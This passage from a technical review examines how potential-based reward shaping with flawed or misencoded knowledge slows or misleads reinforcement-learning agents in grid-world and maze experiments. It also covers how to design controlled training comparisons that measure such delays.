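### Progress and the per-step term

To see what a single step pays, Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

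F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress and is zero if the agent stays where it is. The other part, the per-step term, depends only on the state the agent ends up in. The potential here is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent earns 0.01 each time it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall at the starting position.

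An agent that never leaves the start collects an undiscounted total of 3.24 over an episode of 324 steps, the time limit. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects only about 2.04, with about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task. With discounting, reaching the goal earns more, about 1.78 compared with 0.96 for staying at the start. The theorem concerns discounted totals, so shaping does not change the optimal policy. PPO does not maximize the undiscounted total either, so the 3.24 does not prove that an agent will stay at the start, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

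A positive potential reverses the sign of the per-step term. Standing still then gives a negative shaping reward, but so can a small step in the right direction. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko show that the shaping reward for an improvement is negative unless the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along a corridor of 200 steps, or by 0.005 per step. At γ = 0.99, every correct step from about halfway on has a negative shaping reward, although the potential ranks all the squares correctly. With a negative potential, small steps backwards can receive a small positive reward.

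To fix this, Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially with the expert's rating. If the rating runs from 0 to 1 and the potential is 32 raised to that rating, any improvement of more than 0.003 gets a positive shaping reward, whatever the current rating, and this covers every step in the corridor.

The per-step term also helps to explain an odd result from Gupta, Chandak and colleagues. In CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, shaped agents scored about 9 when the hints rewarded a good policy's actions and 500 when they rewarded a bad policy's. An agent that followed the good hints on two successive steps received (γ − 1) times the hint's value, which is a small penalty for acting correctly. But these potentials depended on the agent's actions as well as on the state, so the theorem did not apply, and the result is weak evidence about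 ordinary potentials.

### A reward for stepping into lava

Setting the potential of terminal states to zero can distort the reward for a single step far more. If all other potentials are negative, entering any terminal state raises the potential to zero, even one where the agent dies.

In an example from Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an agent is halfway to the goal in straight-line distance, so its potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava ends the episode and immediately earns a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. In the formula for an agent with an untrained critic, shaping gives the lava step a credit of 0.5, compared with about 0.08 for a step after which the agent wanders at the same distance.

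The advantage disappears over the whole episode, because an episode that ends in lava and one that ends at the goal have the same discounted shaping total. The agent that died only received its shaping rewards sooner. The task reward then makes reaching the goal better, but an agent needs experience of the goal to learn this, and an untrained agent hasn't reached it yet.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same problem in a task where the agent must fetch a coffee without breaking any decorations. At γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode, and only 0.09 or 0.1 for a step that changes nothing. A designer cannot fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the guarantee requires the same potential at every terminal state.

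Trying to solve this by lowering the potential of the squares beside the lava makes the last step into the lava more rewarding. The shaping reward for that step is −Φ(s), so when Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered Φ(s) by 0.118, the reward rose by 0.118. The change also penalizes the route through the only safe opening, which is in the row of lava. In their tests, lowering the potential had no detectable effect on learning speed.

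### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same constant c to every non-terminal potential changes neither the expert's ranking of states nor the optimal policy, because the discounted shaping total of every completed episode falls by exactly c. But the reward for the step that ends the episode falls by c, while the reward for each earlier step falls by only c(1 − γ). Bahrpeyma therefore warns against treating the constant as irrelevant in tasks that end.

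The next table shows shaping rewards for a goal 12 steps away, with γ = 0.99. The original potential is −b/12, where b is the number of steps left, and the shifted one is 1 − b/12.

| Step | Original potential | Shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still at the start | +0.010 | 0 |
| Standing still next to the goal | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| First step towards the goal | +0.093 | +0.083 |
| Stepping into lava halfway | +0.500 | −0.500 |
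| Stepping into the goal | +0.083 | −0.917 |

The shift removes the reward for standing still and turns the reward for entering lava into a penalty. It also nearly cancels the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets 0.94 from the task, but the total reward for its last step falls from about 1.03 to about 0.03.

Müller and Kudenko use shifts for a different purpose, to match the potential to the agent's starting estimates. When a Q-learning agent first tries an action in a new state, that action's estimate goes up only if the reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. They therefore choose the constant so that every ordinary reward moves by

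b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the starting value and r is the task's usual reward per step. With this choice, progress raises an estimate and the lack of it lowers the estimate, whatever the two numbers are.

In a test of the rule on a grid with an accurate potential, five agents per setting trained for 250,000 steps. When the task gave a reward only at the goal, agents with the matching shift learned the best route quickly, while agents with other shifts did not improve. All the agents had the same knowledge of the task and the same optimal policy.

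When the agent received a reward of -1 for each step, the matching shift made the potentials strongly negative. The potential was set to zero whenever an episode ended, even at the time limit, so every ending produced a large shaping reward. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had run out of time, and it never found the goal.

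Shifts also mattered for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, which was trained ten times per setting. In CartPole, where the reward is 1 per step, agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster than unshaped agents, while those with a positive shift scored close to nothing. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill and the reward is -1 per step, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the tested shifts, 0 and 1. The potential there was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. A potential may therefore perform poorly because its constant is badly chosen, even if the knowledge it contains is sound.

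### Straight-line and shortest-path potentials compared

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested PPO, which none of these experiments used. They did 160 runs of three million steps each, with ten seeds per condition. They preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before starting. Their preprint is the most direct test so far of how a flawed potential affects a policy-gradient agent, though it covers only two small tasks and one PPO configuration.

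Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and must reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes with every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it.

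One potential uses the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls and lava. The other uses the length of the shortest open path. Both use the full map, so the shaping rewards depend on information that the agent cannot see. Both also keep their usual value when time runs out. This strictly breaks the terminal rule, but the effect on the ranking of policies is small because 0.99³²⁴ is only about 0.04.

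The straight-line potential is only mildly wrong here. Since the start and the goal are in opposite corners, every step along the shortest path reduces the straight-line distance. The potential misleads an agent that has walked past the opening, because the agent needs to go back but the squares ahead are still closer to the goal than the opening is.

The agent's success rate was measured every 20,000 steps on 20 maps kept out of training. The next table gives the average AUC, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned in parentheses. An agent that always succeeded would have an AUC of 1.

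| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |

The clearest delay occurred on SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, where the straight-line potential lowered the AUC by 0.12 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.16; p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). All ten shaped agents learned the task, and their final success rate was 93%, close to the baseline's 96%. Over three million steps, a gap of 0.12 is equivalent to about 360,000 steps without a success, although the slightly lower final success rate accounts for part of the gap. This result is the study's best evidence that wrong knowledge slowed learning without preventing it, although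 Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not mention it in their abstract.

The same potential made no detectable difference in the other three settings. On SimpleCrossing with the 7×7 view, the difference from the baseline was +0.02 (interval −0.06 to +0.09). On LavaCrossing, it was −0.12 (−0.39 to +0.16) with the larger view and +0.02 (−0.23 to +0.26) with the smaller one. With ten seeds and such wide intervals, a sizeable delay could have gone unnoticed.

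On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the AUC by 0.27 with the 7×7 view (interval 0.09 to 0.48, p = 0.0499) and by 0.35 with the 5×5 view (0.18 to 0.54, p = 0.007). It also beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 and 0.34, respectively. It probably helped because it leads the agent to the opening in the lava, and finding that opening was the unshaped agent's main difficulty. In a separate analysis of five baseline runs with the 7×7 view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava. On SimpleCrossing, the baseline already had an AUC of about 0.9, so no potential could have improved it much.

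Early deaths rose as the lava calculation predicts. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

With the smaller view, the straight-line potential raised the death rate by 39 percentage points (interval 30 to 48). This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered tests. Both potentials reward the fatal step, but the straight-line one also draws the agent up to the lava where there is no opening, which may explain the larger increase.

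Agents that die more often can still learn faster. With the 5×5 view, agents with the shortest-path potential died more than twice as often as unshaped agents early on, but learned much faster. These deaths do little harm in a simulation, but for a physical robot they could matter more than the time saved.

They had also expected shaping to help more when the agent has a smaller view. Their preregistered measure was the number of steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal, and all four intervals included zero. In the AUC results on SimpleCrossing, shaping instead did worse under the smaller view, but that analysis was exploratory too.

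### An accurate potential that left agents stuck

On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, the shortest-path potential had the worst average in the table, although it is the accurate one. Seven of its ten runs ended with success rates of 94% to 100%. The other three never learned, and in almost every episode they looped until time ran out. No unshaped run failed in this setting. The shaped runs' average AUC was 0.29 lower than the baseline's (interval 0.02 to 0.57), but the corrected p-value was 0.22, so the difference did not pass the preregistered test.

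The per-step term seemed a likely cause of the failed runs. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time had an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal had only 2.11 to 2.14. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore trained ten more agents with the potential shifted by 1, so that standing still no longer earned a reward.

Two of the ten runs still never learned. In the other eight, the shift changed the rewards as intended. Shaping now lowered the reward for an episode by 0.61 to 0.85 if it timed out and by only 0.10 to 0.16 if it reached the goal. But the share of episodes with loops did not fall (47%, compared with 41% before the shift), and the AUC was 0.32 below the baseline, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.55. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still had success rates under 5% in training, compared with three before the shift. The shift also made the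 step into the goal less rewarding, which may have slowed these runs.

The per-step term alone therefore cannot explain the loops. Perhaps the critic could not learn the potential. The potential depends on the agent's position on the full map, but two distant squares can look identical through a 5×5 window, so the critic must give them the same value. Adding a constant to the potential would not help, because the difference between the two squares' potentials would not change.

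Reward scaling is another possible explanation. The training code divides each reward by a running measure of how large returns have been, so the same shaping reward can have a larger or smaller effect as training goes on. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation.

A shaped agent can fall behind the baseline even when its potential is accurate. In this setting, a practitioner who looked only at the average AUC would have blamed the shortest-path potential and preferred the one that ignores walls.

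### A bonus that pays for going in circles

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents on a bonus without the potential-based form, ten on each task with the 7×7 view. Like the bicycle reward, it paid for progress and charged nothing for moving away, with progress measured by the straight-line potential:

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

None of the 20 agents learned, and the AUC was 0.00 on both tasks. When tested without random action choices, the agents went in loops in at least 99.7% of episodes. The same distances in potential-based form gave an AUC of 0.90 on SimpleCrossing and 0.45 on LavaCrossing.

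When an agent walks in a closed loop, its potential ends where it began, so the total rise equals the total fall. The agent receives a bonus for each rise but no penalty for a fall. Each lap therefore yields a bonus equal to the total rise, which is positive unless the potential is the same everywhere on the loop.

In MiniGrid, turning takes a separate action, so shuttling between two neighbouring squares takes six: a step forward, two turns, a step back and two more turns. Each lap earns up to 0.118. Repeated without end, with γ = 0.99, the laps add up to

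0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

This is about as much as an agent can get by reaching the goal, so the bonus can change which policy is optimal. The agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses per timed-out episode. Shuttling between two squares for 324 steps would yield at most about 6.4, so they must have found longer laps, which spend fewer actions on turning.

Potential-based shaping can also reward an agent for going around a loop. If Φ is negative, a six-action loop from a state s back to s earns about 0.06 times the size of Φ(s), and Bahrpeyma points out that single steps around a loop can earn more than that. But if the agent repeats the loop forever, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), the same as on any other path from s, so, as Wiewiora puts it, no cycle yields a net benefit.

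Reward code written by language models can contain such open-ended bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Giving it once per milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which behaviour scores best.

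## Which mistakes in the knowledge cost the most

The only fault in a potential based on straight-line distance is that it ignores obstacles. An expert who writes out a whole plan can make more kinds of mistakes, and the size of a mistake is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. A plan that sends the agent on a long detour may do almost no harm, while a plan that includes one door that doesn't exist can ruin a training run.

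Researchers have tested at least seven kinds of error:

- The plan includes an impossible step, such as walking through a door that isn't there.
- It includes an item that doesn't exist.
- It leaves out part of the goal.
- It puts the right steps in the wrong order.
- It misses a shortcut.
- It includes steps that are possible but useless.
- It rests on a scrambled fact, such as "the key opens green" instead of "the key opens the door".

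### A plan for collecting flags

*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) introduced plan-based shaping and tested it with four of these errors. The 13-by-18 maze has five rooms, two halls and six flags labelled A to F. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, and the reward is proportional to the number of flags collected. Flag D is in the same room as the exit, so an agent can easily settle for picking it up and leaving.

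The expert describes which areas connect and which room holds each flag. A planning program uses this description to work out a sequence of 16 steps, each of which is a move to a neighbouring area or the taking of a flag. The potential is the number of the last step completed. An agent in room E with flags C, E and F has completed six steps, so its potential is 6. The agent still has to learn how to walk from one area to the next, because the plan contains no directions within a room.

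The potential also needs a value for situations that the plan doesn't contain. If that value were zero, an agent leaving the plan at step 6 would get a shaping reward of −6, and it might never leave a step when the next one in the plan was impossible. Grzes and Kudenko instead let the agent keep the potential of the last plan step it visited. With γ = 0.99, each move away from the plan then gives 0.99 × 6 − 6 = −0.06, which is also what the agent gets for standing still. If the agent can reach the same off-plan situation from different plan steps, the algorithm keeps the highest potential it has assigned there.

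They don't mention setting the potential to zero at the exit, which the policy invariance theorem requires and which Efthymiadis and colleagues did in their later version. If each flag was worth 100, as in that version, the leftover potential could add at most 16 to the return, probably too little to make an agent ignore a flag.

The maze is very hard for SARSA. Without shaping, all ten runs of 100,000 episodes ended with the agent collecting only flag D. With a correct plan, some runs collected all six flags. DynaQ, a model-based agent that remembers where each action led and learns from these memories between real steps, did much better. It collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping, and all six in every run with the correct plan.

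Even correct knowledge helped SARSA only if it marked out a single route. Another version of the agent used a potential that came from an abstract model of the whole maze and rose along every promising path to the goal, not just the planned one. In the first 50 episodes of one run, this agent visited 202 combinations of area and flags, compared with 106 for the agent with the plan. It divided its practice among many long routes and didn't learn any of them well before it settled on the short route to flag D.

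### An overlooked door and an imaginary one

Grzes and Kudenko then gave the planner false information. They describe most of the results in words, without success rates:

| Error in the plan | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a door from room E to room B | little harm | little harm |
| Assumes a door from E to B that isn't there | "destructive" | near the optimum, better than no shaping |
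| Leaves out flag B | no better than the flawed plan | better than the flawed plan |
| Visits the flags in a poor order | no better than the flawed plan | better only with an added potential for each flag |

The door the expert overlooked does no harm because the plan includes the rooms on both sides of it. After taking the flags in room E, the agent is at step 6, and the planned route goes back through room C and hall B to room B, which is step 9. If the agent finds the door by chance, it goes straight from step 6 to step 9 and gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91. The planned move to room C earns only 0.93, so the shaping favours the shortcut.

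With the imaginary door, the plan goes straight from room E to room B. The agent can only get there by walking back through room C and hall B, and neither area is on the plan at that point. The agent's potential therefore stays at 6 throughout the walk and doesn't distinguish a step towards room B from a step in any other direction. Meanwhile, the agent can leave the maze and collect the reward for three flags. This probably explains why SARSA fails, though Grzes and Kudenko don't analyse the failure.

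### Flags that the plan invents or omits

An imaginary flag blocks the plan more completely than an imaginary door. Efthymiadis and colleagues describe a maze whose only flag, A, is in room A, close to the start. The plan first sends the agent to room C for a flag that doesn't exist. When the agent enters room C, it reaches step 2 of the plan, and its potential can't rise further because every later step requires the missing flag. The shaping therefore leads the agent away from the real flag and then stops guiding it.

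The plan given to the agents included one, two or three flags that did not exist, and up to eight in further tests. SARSA agents that could not correct the plan stayed below the optimum for all 50,000 episodes, and their behaviour hardly changed after the first 5,000. The experiments had no baseline without reward shaping, so they show that agents did worse with the incorrect plan than with a correct one, but not that they would have done better with no plan.

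Leaving out a flag causes the opposite problem. The plan identifies a situation by the agent's location and the exact set of flags it holds. If the plan omits flag B and the agent picks it up anyway, no later situation in that episode matches the plan. The agent isn't penalized for this, but it gets no more guidance. Collecting flags in a better order than the planned one also removes the guidance, but only until the agent's location and flags match the plan again.

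An error in the plan therefore slows learning only a little if the better route leads back to a situation with a higher potential, as the route through the overlooked door does. It slows learning much more if the better route never returns to the plan, or if the agent can't get further through the plan because the next step requires something that doesn't exist.

### Why rehearsal helps

An agent might find the omitted flag by chance and reach the exit 30 steps later. Basic SARSA passes the extra reward back by only one step per visit, as in the seven-square maze, so the agent would have to repeat the detour about 30 times before its estimate for turning towards the flag changed. It is unlikely to do so because it usually follows the route it already prefers. Efthymiadis and colleagues used eligibility traces, but these shrank to 40% of their previous size with each step, so an action ten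 steps back received only about a ten-thousandth of the correction.

DynaQ stores each transition and repeatedly applies the update rule to the stored transitions between real steps, so the extra reward can spread back to the turning without the agent walking the route again. In a maze where actions always have the same effect, the agent needs to experience each transition only once. This fits the two cases in which DynaQ recovered, the imaginary door and the omitted flag, since one lucky detour gives the agent all the transitions it needs.

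Rehearsal can't supply experience that the agent doesn't have. To discover a better order for collecting the flags, the agent must complete most of a different tour. DynaQ managed this only when the potential also rose by one for each flag the agent held, regardless of order, so that the agent was also rewarded for flags it picked up off the plan.

### Two readings of the same experiments

Grzes and Kudenko concluded that agents did best with plan-based shaping even when the plan had errors. The agents didn't always reach the optimum, but Grzes and Kudenko argue that an acceptable policy in a reasonable time is often enough. The less favourable 2016 summary, that a flawed plan can be worse than none, repeats a 2013 abstract by Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*.

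The original paper gives this claim little support. The only result that could match it is SARSA with the imaginary door, and the paper gives no number for "destructive". Without shaping, the SARSA agent collected only one flag, so it could have done only a little worse. In the other cases, SARSA improved a lot by matching the flawed plan, because a plan that omits flag B still collects five flags.

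### Useless steps and long plans

*Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning in Long-Sequence Sparse-Reward Tasks* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) reports a clearer case of knowledge doing worse than no knowledge. In its household task, an agent has to find two keys, unlock two doors and recharge itself before it reaches the goal. By the end of 500,000 steps, 40% of the unshaped Q-learning runs solved the task reliably. With a plan that didn't specify which key fits which door, all runs did. When the plan included ten useless steps in the first room, ordinary plan-based shaping had a success rate of zero throughout training.

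The extra steps are easy to complete, so they don't block the plan. They do harm through the per-step term, because the cost of standing still rises with the potential while the reward for completing the next step does not. Müller and colleagues calculate how long an agent can search for its next subgoal before these costs use up the reward for the last one. For a move from potential k to k + 1, with γ = 0.99, the limit is

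n = ln((k + 1)/k) / ln(1/0.99) − 1

This gives 68 steps for k = 1, but only 8 for k = 10 and 5 for k = 15. Ten useless steps at the start therefore greatly reduce how long the agent persists once the real task begins.

Their remedy is an exponential potential, like the one Müller and Kudenko later used. In these tests, the potential grows 32-fold with each completed step, which makes the limit 344 steps everywhere in the plan. With the same ten useless steps, agents using it had the highest success rate of all the methods tested. The error in the knowledge was the same in both cases, so the failure was due to how the potential encoded it.

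The exponential potential also worked when the plan's steps were in the wrong order. In a crafting task based on Minecraft, the plan began with gathering four pieces of wood, although the agent could carry only one at a time. All ten runs with the exponential potential solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. Only one run with the ordinary potential solved it, unreliably and at the very end, and no run without shaping did. With both potentials, the agent could skip a step it was unable to complete, so an impossible step did not hold the potential constant the way an imaginary flag does in the flag maze.

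These agents also had some protection from bad plans. Their exploration rate, ε, started at 1, so their actions were entirely random at first, and it fell by 5% each time they reached the goal. A misleading potential could therefore do little to keep them from the goal early in training. Agents that start with a small ε lack this protection.

Wrong subgoal orders remain a practical concern because language models now write such plans. In *STO-RL* (2026), for example, a language model orders the subgoals, and the potential depends on how far the agent has progressed through them.

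### Scrambled facts

*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) separates missing knowledge from false knowledge. The knowledge comes from a knowledge graph, a list of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as (key, opens, door). In the main task, set in a small MiniGrid world, the agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to the goal. Three facts are critical for this task, and each must be in the graph for its term to count toward the potential. Holding the key adds 1, having an open door in view adds 2, and having the goal in view adds 1, all multiplied by 0.5.

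Syed trained PPO agents for 120,000 steps, with 15 seeds per condition, and varied how many critical facts the graph contained and whether they were true. For comparison, Syed also used the graph as an action mask, which forbids actions the graph does not support. The unshaped baseline had an AUC of 0.39.

| Critical facts in the graph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, true facts | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
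| Shaping, false facts | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Mask, true facts | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Mask, false facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shaped agents given false facts did about as well as the baseline. Pooled over all conditions, the difference was −0.04 standard deviations (p = 0.87). Syed interprets this as evidence that shaping "harmlessly ignores incorrect knowledge".

This result was almost inevitable given how Syed corrupted the facts. Syed replaced the second half of a fact with a random word, so (key, opens, door) might become (key, opens, green). The code that computes the potential checks only for the true fact. If that fact is missing, its term drops out and no other term replaces it, so the agent isn't rewarded for approaching green objects. False facts therefore mostly turned the shaping off, and the experiment compared agents that had little or no shaping with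 agents that had none. An outdated map, by contrast, gives a high potential to the wrong place.

Syed tested shaped agents after shuffling the links between things in the graph. In 30 runs per condition, shuffling reduced the agents' AUC from 0.65 to 0.45, close to the baseline's 0.39 (p = 0.006). This is good evidence that the benefit came from the specific facts and not just from having extra rewards, but it is little help in estimating the harm that misleading facts could do.

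### When correct shaping harms the agent

In Syed's tests with tabular Q-learning, shaping with even a correct graph halved the agent's AUC, from 0.26 to 0.13, and reduced its solve rate from 0.37 to 0.03. These results contradict Syed's claim that shaping based on a wrong graph can "at worst be uninformative", because an uninformative reward would leave the agent at its baseline. Syed bases this claim on the policy invariance theorem. When its conditions hold, the theorem does guarantee that a wrong graph can't harm the optimal policy, as Syed also argues, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn as well as it would without shaping.

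Syed then varied the strength of the shaping, with five seeds per setting:

| Scale of the potential | 0 (no shaping) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Solve rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At the smallest scale, the AUC was back at the baseline's level, but the agents still did not solve the task. Syed defines the solve rate as the fraction of seeds that reach the goal, but a fraction of five seeds can't be 0.53 or 0.01, so these figures must measure something else. Even so, the gap between 0.53 and at most 0.02 is large.

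Syed's explanation is that the shaping rewards are too large and variable for a tabular agent. At a scale of 0.5, an agent that holds the key gets a shaping reward of about −1 for turning away from the open door and about +1 for turning back, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Wiewiora's result on starting estimates suggests a related cause. At this scale, an agent with the key, the open door and the goal in view has a potential of 2, twice the highest possible return, so it behaves as if its starting estimates were far too high. At a scale of 0.1, the same potential is 0.4, which is consistent with the recovery in AUC but doesn't explain the failure to solve the task.

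Syed didn't test false facts with the tabular agent. False facts mostly switch the shaping off, so they would probably have brought this agent closer to the baseline and made it learn faster with a wrong graph than with a correct one. In the discussion, Syed concludes more carefully that a wrong graph is at worst neutral for a sufficiently robust learner, but a practitioner can't know in advance whether a learner is robust enough.

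### Advice that is right in most places

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, tested false knowledge that stayed active in tasks that never end, where agents maximize the average reward per step. Their expert gives advice in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay in the kitchen". The potential is highest for actions that are certain to follow the rule, and it usually falls with distance from the places where the agent can follow it. Because the potential depends on actions as well as states, the agent adds it back to its learned estimates when choosing an action. Jiang and colleagues prove that this recovers the optimal policy for any potential.

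In one task, a cleaning robot received the kitchen rule although part of the corridor also needed cleaning. Over 100 runs, the shaped robot did better than the unshaped one at first and later learned to sweep the corridor too. In a version of CartPole that never ends, the advice was to keep the cart within 2 units of the centre, although the task allowed 2.4. Shaping still improved learning considerably, while most unshaped agents failed to stay in range. In a 6-by-6 grid, the advice was to move only down or right. A wall blocked that route from some squares, but the shaped agents still beat the baseline.

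All three pieces of advice were only partly wrong. A robot that stays in the kitchen still does much of its job, and a cart that keeps within 2 units also keeps within 2.4. In the grid, the agent moved to a random square each time it reached the goal or failed to reach it within 100 steps, so it often started beyond the wall and could learn the rest of the route from there. An agent that always starts on the wrong side, like the one in the undervalued corridor, never gets such a start. Jiang and colleagues did not study advice designed to hinder the agent, which they leave to future work.

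### Knowledge as a hard constraint

The same experiments also tested shielding, which blocks every action that would go against the advice. When the advice was accurate, shielding did at least as well as shaping and often better, because the agent wasted no time on forbidden actions. With inaccurate advice, the shielded agents didn't learn the optimal policy. The robot, for example, never discovered the dirt in the corridor, however long it trained.

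Shaping with wrong knowledge changes how long the agent takes to learn, but a wrong hard constraint can also change what it is able to learn. If every optimal policy needs a certain action in a certain state, and the constraint forbids that action there, the agent can't follow any optimal policy. Syed proves this, and the action masks in the table above show an example. With three false facts, the AUC was zero because the agent couldn't pick up the key or open the door.

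True but incomplete facts did less damage, but with only one or two of them the masked agents still had a lower AUC than agents without any knowledge. Syed counted how often the mask blocked an essential action during random play:

| Facts in the graph | Share of all actions blocked | Share of essential actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 true | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 true | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| 1 true | 17.8% | 53.3% |
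| None | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| 3 false | 13.4% | 81.6% |

As the knowledge gets worse, the mask blocks fewer actions overall but more of the important ones. Counting blocked actions therefore cannot show whether a constraint is safe.

A softer mask, which makes unsupported actions less likely without forbidding them, was less fragile. Compared with the stricter mask, it raised the solve rate from 0.30 to 0.47 with one true fact and from 0.45 to 0.67 with two, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.89 when the graph was complete. When the facts were false, the softer mask reached a solve rate of only 0.10, and the agent would have done much better with no mask.

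A method can also be too rigid even if it doesn't forbid individual actions. In their crafting task, Müller and colleagues compared reward shaping to ASGRL, an agent that uses the plan to split a task into subtasks and learns each one separately. ASGRL needs a plan that works for at least one route to the goal. The plan with the wrong order didn't work for any route, and the agent never succeeded.

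### When partly wrong knowledge is worth using

Partly wrong knowledge can help most when the unshaped agent does badly. In the flag maze, a poor plan can help SARSA collect several more flags, and in the crafting task unshaped agents never succeeded. If the baseline already learns well, such knowledge can help little, and any delay it causes is easier to see. Unshaped agents solved a smaller task based on the game Mario within 250,000 steps, and a plan with an impossible step and a missing key helped only slightly. In SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, where the baseline's AUC was 0.94, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that even a mildly wrong potential slowed PPO.

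The correct part of the knowledge must also be able to guide the agent after it meets the error; a weak baseline alone isn't enough. An expert can check this before training by following a plausible route to the goal, assuming that one doubtful step is wrong, and calculating the potential at each stage. If the potential soon rises again, the agent has a way around the error. If it stays flat until the end, the correct knowledge after that step gives the agent no guidance. The household task shows that the check should also cover how fast the potential grows. Every step in its overlong plan was possible, but agents with the ordinary potential never solved the task, while 40% of the unshaped runs did.

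## Measuring the delay by comparing training runs

Tracing a plan by hand can reveal a likely problem before training, but only training runs can show that the plan slowed an agent. One slow run isn't enough, because the agent might have been just as slow without the plan. The usual test is to train the agent many times with different shaping rewards, keeping the algorithm, its settings, the task and the number of steps the same.

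### Four conditions

A full comparison includes agents trained with the doubtful knowledge, with no knowledge, with correct knowledge if it is available, and with a scrambled version of the doubtful knowledge that gives rewards of similar size.

| Doubtful knowledge compared with | What a difference shows | What stays unknown without this condition |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | The knowledge made learning faster or slower overall | Whether there was a delay at all |
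| Correct knowledge | The errors changed the speed of learning | Whether the errors or the shaping itself caused the delay |
| Scrambled knowledge | The content of the knowledge matters | Whether any extra rewards of that size would have done the same |

Engineers most often lack the correct-knowledge condition, which matters because an agent shaped with correct knowledge can also fall behind the baseline, as Syed's tabular agent did.

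Shuffling the old map's potentials among the squares can make the shaping rewards much larger. In the seven-square maze, for example, a shuffle that gives A 4, B 0, C 3, D 1, X 2 and Y 1 uses the same numbers but raises the average difference between neighbouring squares from 1 to 2.4. A better control is to move the supposed exit to a random square and recalculate the distances. Each run should have its own scramble, as in Syed's shuffled-graph test, because a single one might happen to be helpful.

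Missing controls can make a result look clearer than it is. In a grid-world task examined in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), agents with memory beat agents without it by 25 percentage points. The gap shrank to 3.3 points when a memory-free agent of the same size also received the current time step, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from the ability to count steps.

### Keeping the runs comparable

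All conditions should use the same list of seeds, so that runs with the same seed start with the same network weights and train on the same sequence of maps. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing these runs reduces the effect of chance on the comparison, provided that seeds that do well in one condition tend to do well in the other. If the paired results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them, so half as many runs give the same precision.

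Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent and environment share a generator, the shaped and unshaped agents stop getting the same maps once one agent has used more random numbers than the other. This happens soon because the two agents behave differently.

The scores, always measured in task reward, can come from test episodes with learning paused or from the training episodes. Test episodes leave out the reward lost to exploration during training, so early deaths in lava, for example, appear only in the training scores.

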